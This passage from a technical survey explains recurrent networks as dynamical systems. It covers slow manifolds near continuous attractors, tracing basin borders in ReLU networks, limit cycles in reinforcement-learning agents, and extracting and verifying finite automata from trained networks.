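A 1% change in the weights makes little difference after 10 time units, but after 1,000 the original value is lost. The network with positive $\delta$ still stores one bit, the sign of the difference, while the network with negative $\delta$ stores nothing. Mathematicians call a system structurally unstable if arbitrarily small changes to its equations can alter its long-run behaviour in this way. Training adjusts weights in small, noisy steps, so it is unlikely to produce an exact line attractor in a general-purpose network.

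### Why a slow manifold survives

The disturbance removes the line of fixed points, but the state still quickly approaches a line, then drifts slowly along it. In the equations above, $x_1 + x_2$ now settles at $2/(2 + \delta)$ instead of 1, so for $\delta = -0.01$ the new line is $x_1 + x_2 \approx 1.005$. The line shifts only slightly because a pull of strength 2 across it opposes the disturbance. The state drifts because the eigenvalue along the original line was 0, so no pull opposes the disturbance in that direction.

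The persistent manifold theorem, which Neil Fenichel proved in a general form, extends this to other systems. Suppose that $\dot x = f(x)$ has a continuous attractor $M_0$, and add a perturbation $\epsilon\, p(x)$, where $p$ has maximum size 1. The theorem has three conditions:

- The function $f$ is sufficiently smooth.
- $M_0$ is connected and compact, so it is in one piece, bounded, and includes any ends.
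- $M_0$ is normally hyperbolic. For a continuous attractor, this means that the eigenvalues along $M_0$ have real part zero, while those across it have negative real parts that stay away from zero by a fixed margin at every point.

Then for every sufficiently small $\epsilon$ there is a slow manifold $M_\epsilon$, a smooth deformation of $M_0$ that lies close to $M_0$ and still attracts nearby states. A state on $M_\epsilon$ stays on it, except that it may leave at the ends, and its speed along $M_\epsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $\epsilon$. The two-unit network is not smooth, because ReLU has a corner, but Ságodi and colleagues cite an extension that covers it. The theorem doesn't specify how small $\epsilon$ must be, so further calculation is needed to show that it applies to a particular trained network.

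On a ring, the drift can take two forms. Replacing $\dot\theta = 0$ in the earlier example with $\dot\theta = -\epsilon \sin 3\theta$ leaves three stable points on the circle, with three unstable ones between them. Replacing it with $\dot\theta = \epsilon$ makes the state circle slowly forever. Ságodi and colleagues saw the first form when they randomly changed the weights of a six-neuron model of the fly's sense of direction. The ring of fixed points broke up into 2 to 12 separate points, but the ring survived as an invariant set.

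They also bound the resulting memory error. Let $\varphi$ be the velocity along the slow manifold $M$, and let $x(t, x_0)$ be the state at time $t$ after a start at $x_0$. Then

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{vol}\,M}\int_M |x(t, x_0) - x_0|\,dx_0 \;\le\; t\,\lVert\varphi\rVert_\infty$$

The left side is the average error over all stored values, and the right side is the elapsed time multiplied by the highest speed anywhere on the manifold. The bound holds because a state cannot travel further than this speed allows in the elapsed time. In the two-unit network with $\delta = -0.01$, a difference between −1 and 1 changes by at most 0.01 per time unit, so the error in the difference is at most $0.01t$. After 10 time units the bound is 0.1, while the true average error is about 0.05. After 100 time units the bound reaches 1, the largest error possible in this network, so it is no longer useful from then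 on.

The stored value is therefore not exactly invariant in such a network, however well the network performs. The bound above does hold, but it loosens with time, as the bound of $3t$ did for the toy network. Anyone relying on the memory has to decide how long it must last and how much error is acceptable.

### Trained networks and longer delays

The theorem describes what lies near a continuous attractor, but it doesn't imply that training leads there. To test whether it does, Ságodi and colleagues trained networks on two tasks with angles. One was to track a heading by adding up angular velocity, and the other was to remember a target's position on a circle and later point to it. They trained LSTMs, GRUs and plain recurrent networks with three different nonlinearities, using 64, 128 or 256 units and ten networks of each type and size. They added noise to the hidden state during training,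 which favours networks that pull a disturbed state back to where it was.

To find the slow manifold, they ran each trained network without input, kept the slow parts of its path and fitted a closed curve through them. They report that every solution had a slow manifold with the same topology as the stored angle, but they describe the shape in detail only for a representative set. Most often it was a ring with alternating stable points and saddles, and the number of points varied considerably between networks. In the examples they checked, the largest eigenvalue fluctuated around zero along the ring, with a clear gap to the next. These findings come from simulated paths, and the top speed in the error bound was also measured, so they do not prove that the results hold for every state on the ring.

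The networks were trained on the heading task with sequences of 256 steps. Those that learned it well stored an angle accurately for that long, with errors within the bound. Over much longer delays, the stored angle drifts to a stable point, and the final error depends on how far apart these points are. With $n$ evenly spaced stable points and saddles halfway between them, the error is at most $180°/n$ and averages $90°/n$, so four points give an average of 22.5° and twelve give 7.5°. In the trained networks, the average final error was roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points. Networks that are equally accurate at 256 steps can therefore differ greatly in accuracy at 10,000.

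### A decision network whose fixed points come and go

Inputs can change a network's fixed points as much as weights can. *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marraffa, Krause and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a 100-unit network trained on a decision task introduced by Mante and colleagues (2013). The network receives two sensory inputs, each positive or negative, and a context cue that selects one of them. It must output the sign of the selected input. Mante and colleagues explained such networks with a line attractor along which evidence accumulates.

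Marraffa and colleagues held the inputs constant, removed the noise and varied the selected input from −0.15 to 0.15. Two stable fixed points, one for each decision, were present throughout. Other fixed points appeared or vanished in pairs at four input values near zero. As a result, a slow curve can't be tracked in the usual way, by following a fixed point on it as the input changes.

Marraffa and colleagues used normal hyperbolicity instead. An invariant curve with some movement along it meets this condition if nearby states approach the curve faster than states on it converge. Checking the fixed points is enough, because paths along this curve begin and end only there. The computed eigenvalues met the condition over the whole range of inputs. For an input value where two fixed points merge, they use a separate argument to show that there is a smooth curve. They conclude that a single one-dimensional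 slow manifold persists for all these inputs, deforming smoothly while fixed points on it appear and disappear. The conclusion depends on numerically computed fixed points and eigenvalues, and they work through only one of the four changes in detail.

This also changes the explanation of how the network decides. With the sensory inputs off, the apparent line attractor is a slow path towards one stable point near the starting state. When the selected input comes on, an unstable point, whose position depends on the input, separates the two decisions. At an input of 0.036, the input's direct push along the curve was towards the wrong decision, so an account based only on adding up pushes along a line would predict that decision. The network still reached the correct decision because it had started on the correct side of the unstable point.

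Their last example is a 256-unit network that has to remember an angle. Earlier researchers had described a ring attractor in it, but Marraffa and colleagues found a loop with just one stable point and one unstable point. At the stable point, states approached the loop about 100 times as fast as they drifted along it. If the delay were long enough, the states for almost every angle would drift to the stable point, and the network would give the same answer for all of them. It can do the task only because it has to respond before that happens.

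## Cycles, basins of attraction and chaos

Unlike the angle memory that Marraffa and colleagues studied, many networks have several attractors, and the starting state determines which one the network reaches. The border between two basins of attraction therefore limits how large a disturbance the network can absorb before it switches from one memory or decision to another. Two units are enough to show such a border:

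$$p_t = \tanh(1.5\,p_{t-1} - 3\,q_{t-1}) + q_{t-1}, \qquad q_t = 0.5\,q_{t-1}$$

When $q$ is 0, this is the one-bit memory again, with stable points at $p = \pm 0.859$ and an unstable point at 0. For other states, $s = p - 2q$ determines where the state ends up, because it follows $s_t = \tanh(1.5\,s_{t-1})$ whatever $q$ is. The state converges to $p = 0.859$ if $s$ is positive and to $p = -0.859$ if $s$ is negative. If $s$ is exactly 0, it stays 0 while $q$ halves at every step, so the state converges to the unstable point.

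### The two manifolds of a saddle

The unstable point is a saddle, with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. Its stable manifold is the set of states that converge to it, here the line $p = 2q$. Its unstable manifold is the set of states that converge to it when the network runs backwards, here the part of the $p$-axis between the two stable points. Despite the name, the outcome is most fragile on the stable manifold, since a tiny push off it sends the state to one attractor or the other, depending on the side.

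A stable manifold can separate two basins only if it has one dimension fewer than the state space, so the saddle must have exactly one unstable direction. Two of the fixed points in the 1,000-unit three-bit memory have four unstable directions, so their stable manifolds have only 996 dimensions, and the state can go round them as a person can walk round a pole. Even a stable manifold with one dimension fewer than the state space does not always separate two basins. In the angle memory, states on either side of the unstable point drift round the loop in opposite directions and reach the same stable point.

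### Tracing a border through a ReLU network

*Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs*, by Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues, gives an algorithm for tracing these manifolds. The algorithm uses the linearity of a ReLU network as long as the same units stay on. The steps for a stable manifold are as follows.

1. Find a saddle with SCYFI, the search for exact fixed points and cycles.
2. In the saddle's own linear region, take the flat piece that the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 1 in size span.
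3. Sample points on this piece and run them backwards until they land in neighbouring regions.
4. Fit the next piece of the manifold to the points in each new region.
5. Repeat from the new pieces until no new regions turn up or the iterations run out.

For an unstable manifold, one starts from the eigenvectors with eigenvalues above 1 in size and runs the points forwards.

The following network shows why a border bends:

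$$a_t = 2a_{t-1} - \mathrm{ReLU}(b_{t-1} - 1), \qquad b_t = 0.5\,b_{t-1}$$

Its saddle is at (0, 0). Where $b$ is below 1, the stable manifold is the line $a = 0$. A state with $b$ between 1 and 2 moves into that region after one step, and it lands on the line if $a = 0.5b - 0.5$. A state with $b$ between 2 and 4 lands on this second piece of the manifold if $a = 0.625b - 0.75$. The manifold therefore bends slightly at $b = 2$, although both sides of the bend are in the same region of the network. Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues fit one piece per region, using PCA if it is flat and a nonlinear version of PCA if it is curved. Extending the first sloping piece across the whole region would put the manifold at $a = 1.5$ when $b = 4$, but the true value is 1.75. The traced manifold can therefore be approximate outside the saddle's own region.

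The algorithm also assumes that the update map is invertible, so that every state has exactly one predecessor. Otherwise the stable manifold may consist of disconnected parts, and tracing outwards from the saddle would miss some of them. A trained network may well not be invertible. For example, the update $h_t = W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_{t-1}) + b$ discards the value of any negative unit. Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues deal with this by penalising negative determinants of the Jacobian during training. Applying the penalty in 1% of the linear regions made their networks almost entirely invertible. This suits a network trained to model recorded data, but it does not help with a network that is already in use.

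To check a traced manifold, they run the network from points on it and from random points nearby. If $h^*$ is the saddle, each starting state $h_0$ gets the value

$$\delta(h_0) = \min_k \frac{\lVert F^k(h_0) - h^* \rVert^2}{\lVert h_0 - h^* \rVert^2}$$

where $F^k$ means $k$ steps of the network, forwards for a stable manifold. This is near 0 if the state comes very close to the saddle. The quality score is the share of random points whose $\delta$ exceeds that of every sampled point on the manifold, minus the median $\delta$ on the manifold. A perfect score is 1.

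| Network fitted to | State entries | ReLU units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duffing oscillator (two resting positions) | 2 | 10 | 0.97 |
| Simulated two-way decision | 15 | 6 | 0.95 |
| Lorenz model of convection (chaotic) | 3 | 20 | 0.78 |
| Voltage of a cortical neuron | 25 | 6 | 0.76 |

A high score means that the traced points lead to the saddle, but not that the algorithm found the whole border, because a missing piece wouldn't change the score. In the worst case, the computation required doubles with each added ReLU unit, as does the number of linear regions. Tracing only the regions that the data visit reduces the computation but leaves the border unknown elsewhere.

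For other types of network, Dabholkar and Barak (2025), in *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, train a second network to compute a function $\psi$ that is zero on the border between basins. They require $\psi$ to grow as $e^{\lambda t}$ along every path, with $\lambda$ positive. A state on the border goes to a saddle and stays there, so $\psi$ cannot keep growing and must be zero from the start. They tested this on a one-bit memory network with 64 units. Along many curves between the two stable points, the zeros of $\psi$ lay close to the points where simulated runs switched from ending at one stable point to ending at the other.

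### How much disturbance a distance allows

In the 15-dimensional decision network, the stable points for the two choices lie about 0.34 and 0.32 from the border between their basins of attraction. Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues conclude that the choices have about equal weight. They had fitted the network to a simulated model that treats both choices identically, so a good fit should give nearly equal distances. How often the network makes each choice also depends on where the state starts and on the noise.

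If 0.34 is the true shortest distance, then after any single shorter push the state stays in its basin and returns to the same choice. The shortest way across may not point towards the other attractor. In the two-unit example, the stable point at $p = 0.859$ is 0.384 from the line $p = 2q$, and the shortest path there runs mostly along $q$. A push of 0.4 in that direction flips the memory, while a push of 0.8 straight towards the other stable point does not. In Dabholkar and Barak's 64-unit network, the pushes they computed from $\psi$ were also shorter than the direct ones.

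A random push is much less likely to cross the border than a push of the same size in the worst direction. If the border is roughly flat nearby, only about a quarter of the length of a typical random push in 15 dimensions is directed across it, so the push would need a length of about 1.3 to cover a distance of 0.34. But small pushes can add up. A steady input of 0.21 flips the one-unit memory, although its stable points are 0.859 from the border. The distance of 0.34 is also in the network's own units, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how large the disturbances usually are. It is measured only to the pieces of border that the algorithm found, and a missing piece could be closer. I would therefore treat 0.34 as an estimate, not a guaranteed margin.

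The network fitted to the cortical neuron has a stable point for the resting cell and a 38-step cycle for its regular spiking. The border between their basins is about 1.2 from the resting point and 2.3 from the nearest point on the cycle, so in the model the smallest push that can stop the spiking is about twice as large as the smallest that can start it. Many cortical neurons can either rest or spike under the same conditions, so the two attractors are plausible. An experimenter could test the predicted ratio in this particular cell by injecting current.

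### When the manifolds cross

Chaos means that tiny differences between states grow exponentially while the states themselves stay bounded. It can arise when the stable and unstable manifolds of a saddle cross at another point, called a homoclinic point. A state at this point came from the saddle and will return to it. All earlier and later states also lie on both manifolds, so one crossing implies infinitely many. The unstable manifold must stretch and fold repeatedly to pass through them all. By the Smale–Birkhoff theorem, if the manifolds properly cross rather than merely touch, there is a set of chaotic states. This set need not be an attractor, so a run may behave erratically for a while and then settle down.

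Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues found such crossings in a two-unit network and confirmed them with an exact calculation. They checked whether two successive corners of the unstable manifold lie on opposite sides of the stable manifold. If so, the manifolds must cross between those corners.

I find their largest example less convincing. In an 80-unit network fitted to a human electrocardiogram, the algorithm found a crossing between the manifolds of two different saddles, which they take as confirmation of chaos. However, a one-way connection between saddles doesn't imply chaos. For example, suppose a network has two independent one-bit memories and a third unit whose value halves at every step. If the first memory is at exactly 0 and the second starts just above 0, the state travels from one saddle to another, yet every run of this network ends at a fixed point. Chaos would follow if there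 were also a connection back to the first saddle. Better evidence for chaos in the 80-unit network is that small differences grew at an estimated rate of 0.0074 per step, or tenfold in about 300 steps. This suggests that the network is weakly chaotic, but not necessarily that the heart is.

### Loops in agents that repeat a task

The neuron's 38-step cycle is a limit cycle. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* that agents with recurrent networks also settle into limit cycles. They trained agents on mazes and Procgen, a collection of arcade games with computer-generated levels. In each trial, the agent played several episodes in the same maze or level. After a successful episode, it returned to the start but kept its hidden state, so it could use what it had learned about the layout.

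The mazes were 10 × 10 grids, and the agent saw only the 3 × 3 squares around it. Li and colleagues trained plain recurrent networks, GRUs and Mamba with two very different methods: proximal policy optimisation, which follows gradients, and evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights. Once an agent had found a good route, it repeated that route in every episode, and its hidden state traced a closed loop. In a separate test that kept only runs that had closed, the start and end of a loop were around $10^{-5}$ apart in the full state space, so these loops are not an artefact of plotting two principal components.

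The loops also carry information that the agent uses. An agent normally takes about 250 steps to explore a new maze, but it took about 50 when Li and colleagues started it with a hidden state from a finished loop. The benefit remained when they kept only the directions of the state that correlated best with the shape of the route, and disappeared when they randomised those directions.

They then added random noise to the hidden state at one step, without changing the environment or the stream of observations. In most environments the state soon returned to its loop, but in two games, Bossfight and Bigfish, it took much longer. These games have moving enemies or fish, so the agent does not see the same sequence in every episode.

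To measure the recovery, Li and colleagues ran each agent twice, with a tiny difference between the starting states, and recorded the distance $\delta_t$ between the runs. The finite-time Lyapunov indicator over $K$ steps is

$$\lambda_K = \frac{1}{K-1}\left(\log\frac{\delta_{t+1}}{\delta_t} + \log\frac{\delta_{t+2}}{\delta_{t+1}} + \dots + \log\frac{\delta_{t+K}}{\delta_{t+K-1}}\right)$$

A negative value means the runs came closer together, and a positive value means they moved apart. With $K = 1{,}000$, the indicator was consistently negative for trained agents and positive for random networks, both in the mazes and in the game Jumper.

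### What a negative indicator leaves open

The intermediate distances in the sum cancel, leaving $\log(\delta_{t+K}/\delta_t)/(K-1)$. Two runs could therefore move far apart for 500 steps and still get a negative value if they ended up closer than they began. By contrast, *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) defines the true largest Lyapunov exponent as a limit over infinite time and vanishing separation. *Invariance of Lyapunov exponents and Lyapunov dimension for regular and irregular linearizations* (2014) points out that even the sign of the true exponent does not always determine whether a system is stable.

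Li and colleagues call a negative value of the indicator the defining signature of a limit cycle, but a stable fixed point also produces a negative value. The indicator is about −0.93 at either stable point of the one-unit memory, and this value doesn't show that the other stable point exists or that a pulse of 2 moves the state there. Sampled runs with tiny disturbances can't rule out other attractors, or different behavior under larger disturbances or unusual inputs.

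They also computed eigenvalues at 50 points along one GRU agent's loop and concluded that the whole loop lies in a contracting region. Their formula is for a plain tanh network in continuous time and leaves out the inputs. Continuous time matters because the network $h_t = \tanh(-2h_{t-1})$ passes their test at 0, where the eigenvalue is −3, yet each step doubles a small displacement.

Training does not always make behaviour stable. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measured Lyapunov exponents for the physical states of simulated bodies under trained controllers. It reports negative exponents for two training methods on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but positive ones for every method on walking and running tasks.

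### How much of the loop comes from the repeated task

Li and colleagues attribute the loops to the resets. Each reset puts the agent back at the start, where it sees the same things and takes the same actions, so its network receives a repeating input. They prove that if the input repeats every $T$ steps, and the network keeps states in some region within it and always brings them closer together, then every state in that region converges to a single orbit of period $T$. They assume that the network contracts states this way, and support this only with sampled runs.

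An untrained network can also settle into a cycle when its input is periodic. If $h_t = 0.5h_{t-1} + x_t$ receives the inputs 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, its state ends up alternating between 4/3 and 2/3. With no input, the state decays to 0, so the cycle comes entirely from the input. The comparison with random networks doesn't show whether training causes the cycles, because Li and colleagues' random networks were chaotic, and a random network with small enough weights would also have cycled.

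Their better argument is that the agent's loop must sustain itself, since the agent's actions must produce the observations that drive the loop. To test this, they started a trained network from 100,000 random states and repeatedly fed it the observations from one successful route. The network settled into many different loops. Most were "ghost orbits" that would have produced the wrong actions, and only a few tight clusters reproduced the route. So the repeated task can explain why a loop exists and what its period is, but training must explain why the actions are correct.

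The ghost orbits also show that contraction does not hold across the whole state space, because otherwise all 100,000 states would have ended up on the same loop. The good loop's basin of attraction has a boundary, and a large enough disturbance could push the agent across it into a ghost orbit. The distance to that boundary would be a better measure of robustness than the indicator.

### Loops that noise sustains

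In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) found loops in networks whose only input was random noise, which has no periodic pattern to copy. They trained plain ReLU networks to produce sequences with the same statistics as those of a hidden Markov model, which switches at random between a few hidden states and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on the current state.

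Without noise, each trained network always settled at a single fixed point, rather than having a stable point for each hidden state of the model it imitated, as one might expect. With noise, the state of the simpler networks travelled round a closed path in one direction. It moved slowly through some regions, each with its own output probabilities, and quickly between them. Networks that imitated more complex models combined several such paths. A search for fixed points at zero input would have missed these paths and their slow regions.

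In the network that imitated a two-state model, six "kick neurons" start the crossings between slow regions, three for each direction. Larger groups of units accumulate noise until it pushes the kick neurons over their ReLU threshold. When Torre and colleagues silenced the kick neurons, or cut off the noise to the groups that drive them, the state stayed trapped in one slow region. Cutting off the noise to other units did not stop the switching. These interventions are strong evidence for the mechanism, at least in that network.

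They also report that the loop's radius grows in proportion to the variance of the noise, which is harder to accept. Their update, $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t)$, has no constant term, so doubling both the noise and the state exactly doubles the next state. Doubling the noise should therefore double the radius and leave the timing of the crossings unchanged, but it quadruples the variance. Either the trained networks had a constant term that the formula omits, or the proportionality is only approximate.

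The loop is a statistical regularity. Because Gaussian noise is unbounded, a large enough draw can move the state arbitrarily far from its usual path, so no bounded region around the loop is an invariant set.

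## Discrete states: extracting automata and programs from a network

Some tasks require only a few discrete states rather than a continuous quantity. For example, a machine that tracks whether a stream of zeros and ones has so far contained an even or odd number of ones needs two states, Even and Odd. It starts in Even, switches state on every 1 and stays in the same state on every 0. This machine is a finite automaton, which has finitely many states and a fixed table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. If a trained network works like a finite automaton, a small table can describe the computation performed by its thousands of weights.

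A recurrent network can carry out the parity task with a single number:

$$h_t = |h_{t-1} - x_t|, \qquad h_0 = 0$$

(Two ReLU units can compute this, because $|a| = \mathrm{ReLU}(a) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a)$.) The hidden state is 0 after an even number of ones and 1 after an odd number. Trained networks have less exact states. If this one started at 0.1, its state would switch between 0.1 and 0.9, so each automaton state would correspond to a region, or cell, of hidden states, with one cell between 0 and 0.5 and the other between 0.5 and 1. An input of 0 leaves $h$ unchanged, and an input of 1 replaces it with $1 - h$, which moves every state to the other cell. If the network outputs "odd" whenever $h$ is above 0.5, the automaton matches it on sequences of any length.

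In general, a division of the hidden states into cells gives an exact automaton if two conditions hold for every cell:

- All hidden states in the cell produce the same output.
- Each input symbol takes all of them to the same next cell.

Here both conditions follow from the formula. For a large trained network, researchers usually check them only on recorded hidden states, so the automaton they extract summarizes the recorded runs.

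### How the states merge during training

Two input sequences can share an automaton state if adding the same continuation to both always gives two accepted sequences or two rejected ones. For parity, 1 and 100 can share a state because both have an odd number of 1s, but 1 and 11 cannot. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) gives the classical theorem that a finite automaton can recognise a language, meaning a set of sequences, exactly when this rule sorts all sequences into finitely many groups. Such languages are called regular, and the smallest automaton for one has one state per group.

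Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, tracked how these groups form. They trained a 100-unit ReLU network on the parity of all sequences of up to 10 symbols. During training they repeatedly extracted an automaton by giving every sequence its own state and merging states whose hidden vectors coincided. The automaton first grew into a complete tree, with a separate branch for every training sequence. As the training loss reached zero, the branches began to merge, and they kept merging until the automaton was finite. From then on the network was also correct on much longer sequences, which they tested up to length 10,000. All 103,460 pairs of sequences that merged agreed on every later output.

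Their explanation is that nearby hidden states produce similar outputs. If two nearby states need the same output and one already gives it, moving the other closer reduces its error. Their theory predicts merging only if the initial weights are small and there is enough training data. It also predicts that short sequences may stay unmerged, so the network can end up with more states than the task needs.

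If the extracted automaton has $m$ states and agrees with the parity automaton on all sequences of up to $m$ symbols, then it also agrees on all longer ones, by a standard result in automata theory. Agreement on a training set of all sequences of up to 10 symbols is therefore enough for automata with up to 10 states. This guarantee extends to the network only if the merged vectors are exactly equal or satisfy the two conditions above. Otherwise, tiny differences between them could grow over a long sequence.

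*Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) cites Casey's 1996 proof that a network that robustly learns a regular language must organise its state space to correspond to the target automaton.

### Partitions fixed in advance

The early extraction methods divide the hidden states into cells, then find the transitions between them. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, describe the version by Omlin and Giles (1996), who divided the range of each hidden unit into $q$ equal intervals. The search starts from the cell that contains $h_0$, applies every input symbol, records which cell each new hidden state falls in, and repeats this for each new cell until there are no more. A single hidden state from each cell determines that cell's output and transitions.

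With $q = 2$, a network of 8 units has 256 cells, but a network of 50 units has about $10^{15}$. When Weiss and colleagues tried the method on their own networks, they could not extract a complete automaton within 1,000 seconds. The partial automata often had more than 60,000 states and covered almost no sequences of length 1,000.

A common alternative is k-means clustering, which assigns each recorded hidden state to the nearest of $k$ cluster centres. This keeps the number of clusters small, but researchers have to choose $k$. If $k$ is 1 in the parity network, the automaton has one state and gives the same answer for every input. The method doesn't detect when a cluster contains hidden states that behave differently, so researchers try several values of $k$ and pick the best-looking result.

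### Refining the partition as the automaton grows

Weiss and colleagues solve this problem by changing the partition during the extraction. They use L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning an unknown automaton from answers to two kinds of query:

- A membership query asks whether a given sequence belongs to the language.
- An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, for a sequence that it gets wrong.

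If the language is regular and all the answers are right, L\* finds the smallest correct automaton after polynomially many steps.

Running the network answers a membership query. An equivalence query is much harder because nobody can run the network on every sequence. Weiss and colleagues compare the automaton from L\* with a second one built from a partition of the hidden states. They follow both automata in parallel from the start, symbol by symbol. Where the two disagree, at least one is wrong about the network, and running the network on that sequence shows which.

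Suppose the network should accept a sequence if its number of ones is a multiple of three. L\* has proposed an automaton with three states, for remainders 0, 1 and 2, but the partition puts the hidden states after 1 and after 11 in the same cell. The network rejects both sequences, so these outputs don't show whether the two states should be separated. After one more 1, the sequences become 11 and 111. The L\* automaton rejects 11 and accepts 111, while the partition's automaton gives both the same result because they reach the same cell before the last symbol. Running the network on 11 and 111 shows which automaton is wrong.

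| Network on 11 | Network on 111 | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects | Accepts | The L\* automaton is right here, so the cell needs splitting |
| Accepts | Either | 11 is a counterexample to the L\* automaton |
| Rejects | Rejects | 111 is a counterexample to the L\* automaton |

To split a cell, Weiss and colleagues fit a support vector machine, a maximum-margin classifier, to separate the conflicting hidden state from the others in the cell. This adds exactly one cell. The first split is more aggressive and cuts along the ten units with the largest gaps, because otherwise the search could stop at a tiny, wrong automaton. Every counterexample and split comes from sequences that the network has processed, so a bad partition cannot add spurious states to the L\* automaton.

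### Perfect test scores and wrong networks

The method worked well on networks that had learned a simple language. Weiss and colleagues first trained seven GRUs on the Tomita grammars, a standard set of seven small languages of zeros and ones, and extracted the correct automaton from each in under two seconds. They then trained nine GRUs with 50 to 500 units per layer on random ten-state automata. Eight of the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states and one had 155. On random sequences of up to 1,000 symbols, the automata agreed with their networks at least 99.8% of the time. In a larger set of 54 GRUs and LSTMs, 36 extractions produced an automaton for exactly the language the network was supposed to learn.

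The more important results come from networks that had perfect test accuracy but still made errors on other inputs. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses. It made no errors on 40,000 training examples or 2,000 test examples, yet within seconds the extraction found that the network accepted "25.net", "5x.nem" and "2hs.net", none of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling for 400 seconds found no such errors. However, the extraction did not produce a usable automaton. After about three minutes, it had proposed one with 134 states that did little better than guessing on the training set.

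Zero errors in 2,000 examples implies, with 95% confidence, an error rate below about 0.15%, but only on strings from the same source. Here, a program generated valid addresses and altered some of them to make invalid ones. Weiss and colleagues report that such failures were "annoyingly frequent" among networks with perfect scores.

They found another in a GRU trained on balanced parentheses, where every opening parenthesis has a matching closing one. The GRU classified all of its roughly 44,600 training sequences correctly but accepted an unbalanced sequence. No finite automaton recognises this language at every depth, since that requires unlimited counting. With each counterexample, L\* built an automaton that handled one more level of nesting, up to eight. With random sampling in place of the partition, its automata handled only two levels. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural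 Language Acceptors* (2026) uses tree automata, which are better suited to nested structure.

Although any counterexample this method finds is certain to be genuine, the two automata can also agree with each other while both differ from the network. Weiss and colleagues state that convergence doesn't guarantee equivalence, and for one of their own LSTMs the extraction accepted a two-state automaton that turned out to be a poor match.

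### Limits on comparing a network with an automaton

No algorithm can remove this uncertainty in general. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, study language models, which assign a weight to each sequence instead of accepting or rejecting it. Their models have one hidden layer of ReLU units, rational weights and unlimited numerical precision. For these models, two problems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case:

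- Does the network assign the same weight to every sequence as a given weighted automaton?
- Does the network give a weight above some cut-off to any sequence that a given automaton accepts?

If the automaton describes forbidden sequences and the network accepts any sequence with a weight above the cut-off, the second problem is whether the network accepts any forbidden sequence.

The proofs build on a construction by Siegelmann and colleagues that stores a stack of bits as the base-4 digits of one number. A network with two such stacks can simulate any computer program, and no algorithm can decide in general what a program will eventually do. But each bit takes one digit, and a 32-bit floating-point number holds only about 12 base-4 digits. A network running on real hardware has finitely many states, so undecidability doesn't apply to it. Checking every state is still impractical, because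 50 units with 32 bits each have up to $2^{1600}$ combinations.

Comparison remains hard under weaker assumptions. Even over a finite set of sequences, exact equivalence is EXP-hard for the general ReLU models, so the time needed grows exponentially in the worst case. If the weights form a probability distribution, an algorithm can approximate the largest difference between the network and a probabilistic automaton. For example, it can list sequences until they account for more than 99% of the probability under both models. Each remaining sequence then has a probability below 1% under both, so the models can't differ on it by more than 1%. However, the list may be extremely long. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that this approximation is NP-hard over a finite set of sequences, and say that the result extends easily to LSTMs and to networks with finite precision. These worst-case results don't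 rule out a quick proof for a particular network with a convenient structure.

### Do the clusters match the true states?

Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, measured how well clustering works when the right answer is known. They trained plain networks, LSTMs and GRUs on 59 regular languages and kept the 1,350 networks that were at least 80% accurate. For each recorded hidden state, they noted which state the true automaton was in at that moment. The ambiguity of a cluster is

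$$-\sum_q p_q \log_{|Q|} p_q$$

where $p_q$ is the share of the cluster's hidden states that belong to automaton state $q$, and $|Q|$ is the number of automaton states. It is 0 if they all belong to one automaton state and 1 if they are spread evenly over all of them. With two automaton states and a 90–10 split, it is about 0.47.

Logistic regression, trained on the true labels, separated the automaton states perfectly in 91% of the networks. K-means, which doesn't use labels, produced perfect clusters in 58%, even with eight times as many clusters as automaton states. Its average ambiguity was 0.018, but the worst case was 0.67. So the hidden state usually encodes the automaton state, but clustering often fails to isolate it. Mean shift, another clustering method, was perfect in nearly 99% of networks, but it found as many as 1,500 clusters in about 2,500 hidden states, and clusters that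 small are almost certain to be pure.

The need for extra clusters suggests that networks often represent one automaton state with several regions. This is harmless because a standard algorithm merges equivalent states afterwards. GRUs had the clearest clusters and plain ReLU networks the least clear. Muškardin and colleagues conclude that safety-critical applications such as autonomous driving can't rely on clustering alone. Even a perfect score reflects only the hidden states from the 2,000 sequences in each validation set.

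### Looking for violations with a rough automaton

Checking one property may not require a complete automaton. The method in *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) uses L\* and starts from a specification, an automaton that accepts every sequence the network is allowed to accept.

1. Take the current automaton from L\*, which stands in for the network.
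2. Check whether it accepts any sequence that the specification forbids. Between two automata, this check is exact and fast.
3. If it does, run the network on that sequence. If the network accepts it too, report a violation. Otherwise, use the sequence to correct the automaton and return to step 1.
4. If it doesn't, test on random sequences whether the network accepts anything that the automaton rejects. If so, correct the automaton and return to step 1. If not, report that the property holds.

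A reported violation is certain, because the network has just accepted the forbidden sequence, but a report that the property holds relies on random sampling and could be wrong. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of random sequences would expose a mismatch, the probability that $N$ of them all miss it is at most $e^{-\varepsilon N}$. With Khmelnitsky and colleagues' settings, the first test uses about 16,600 sequences, so it is very unlikely to miss a mismatch if $\varepsilon$ is 0.0005 or more. It can still miss forbidden sequences that random sampling rarely produces.

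They compared three methods on 138 pairs of an LSTM and a specification.

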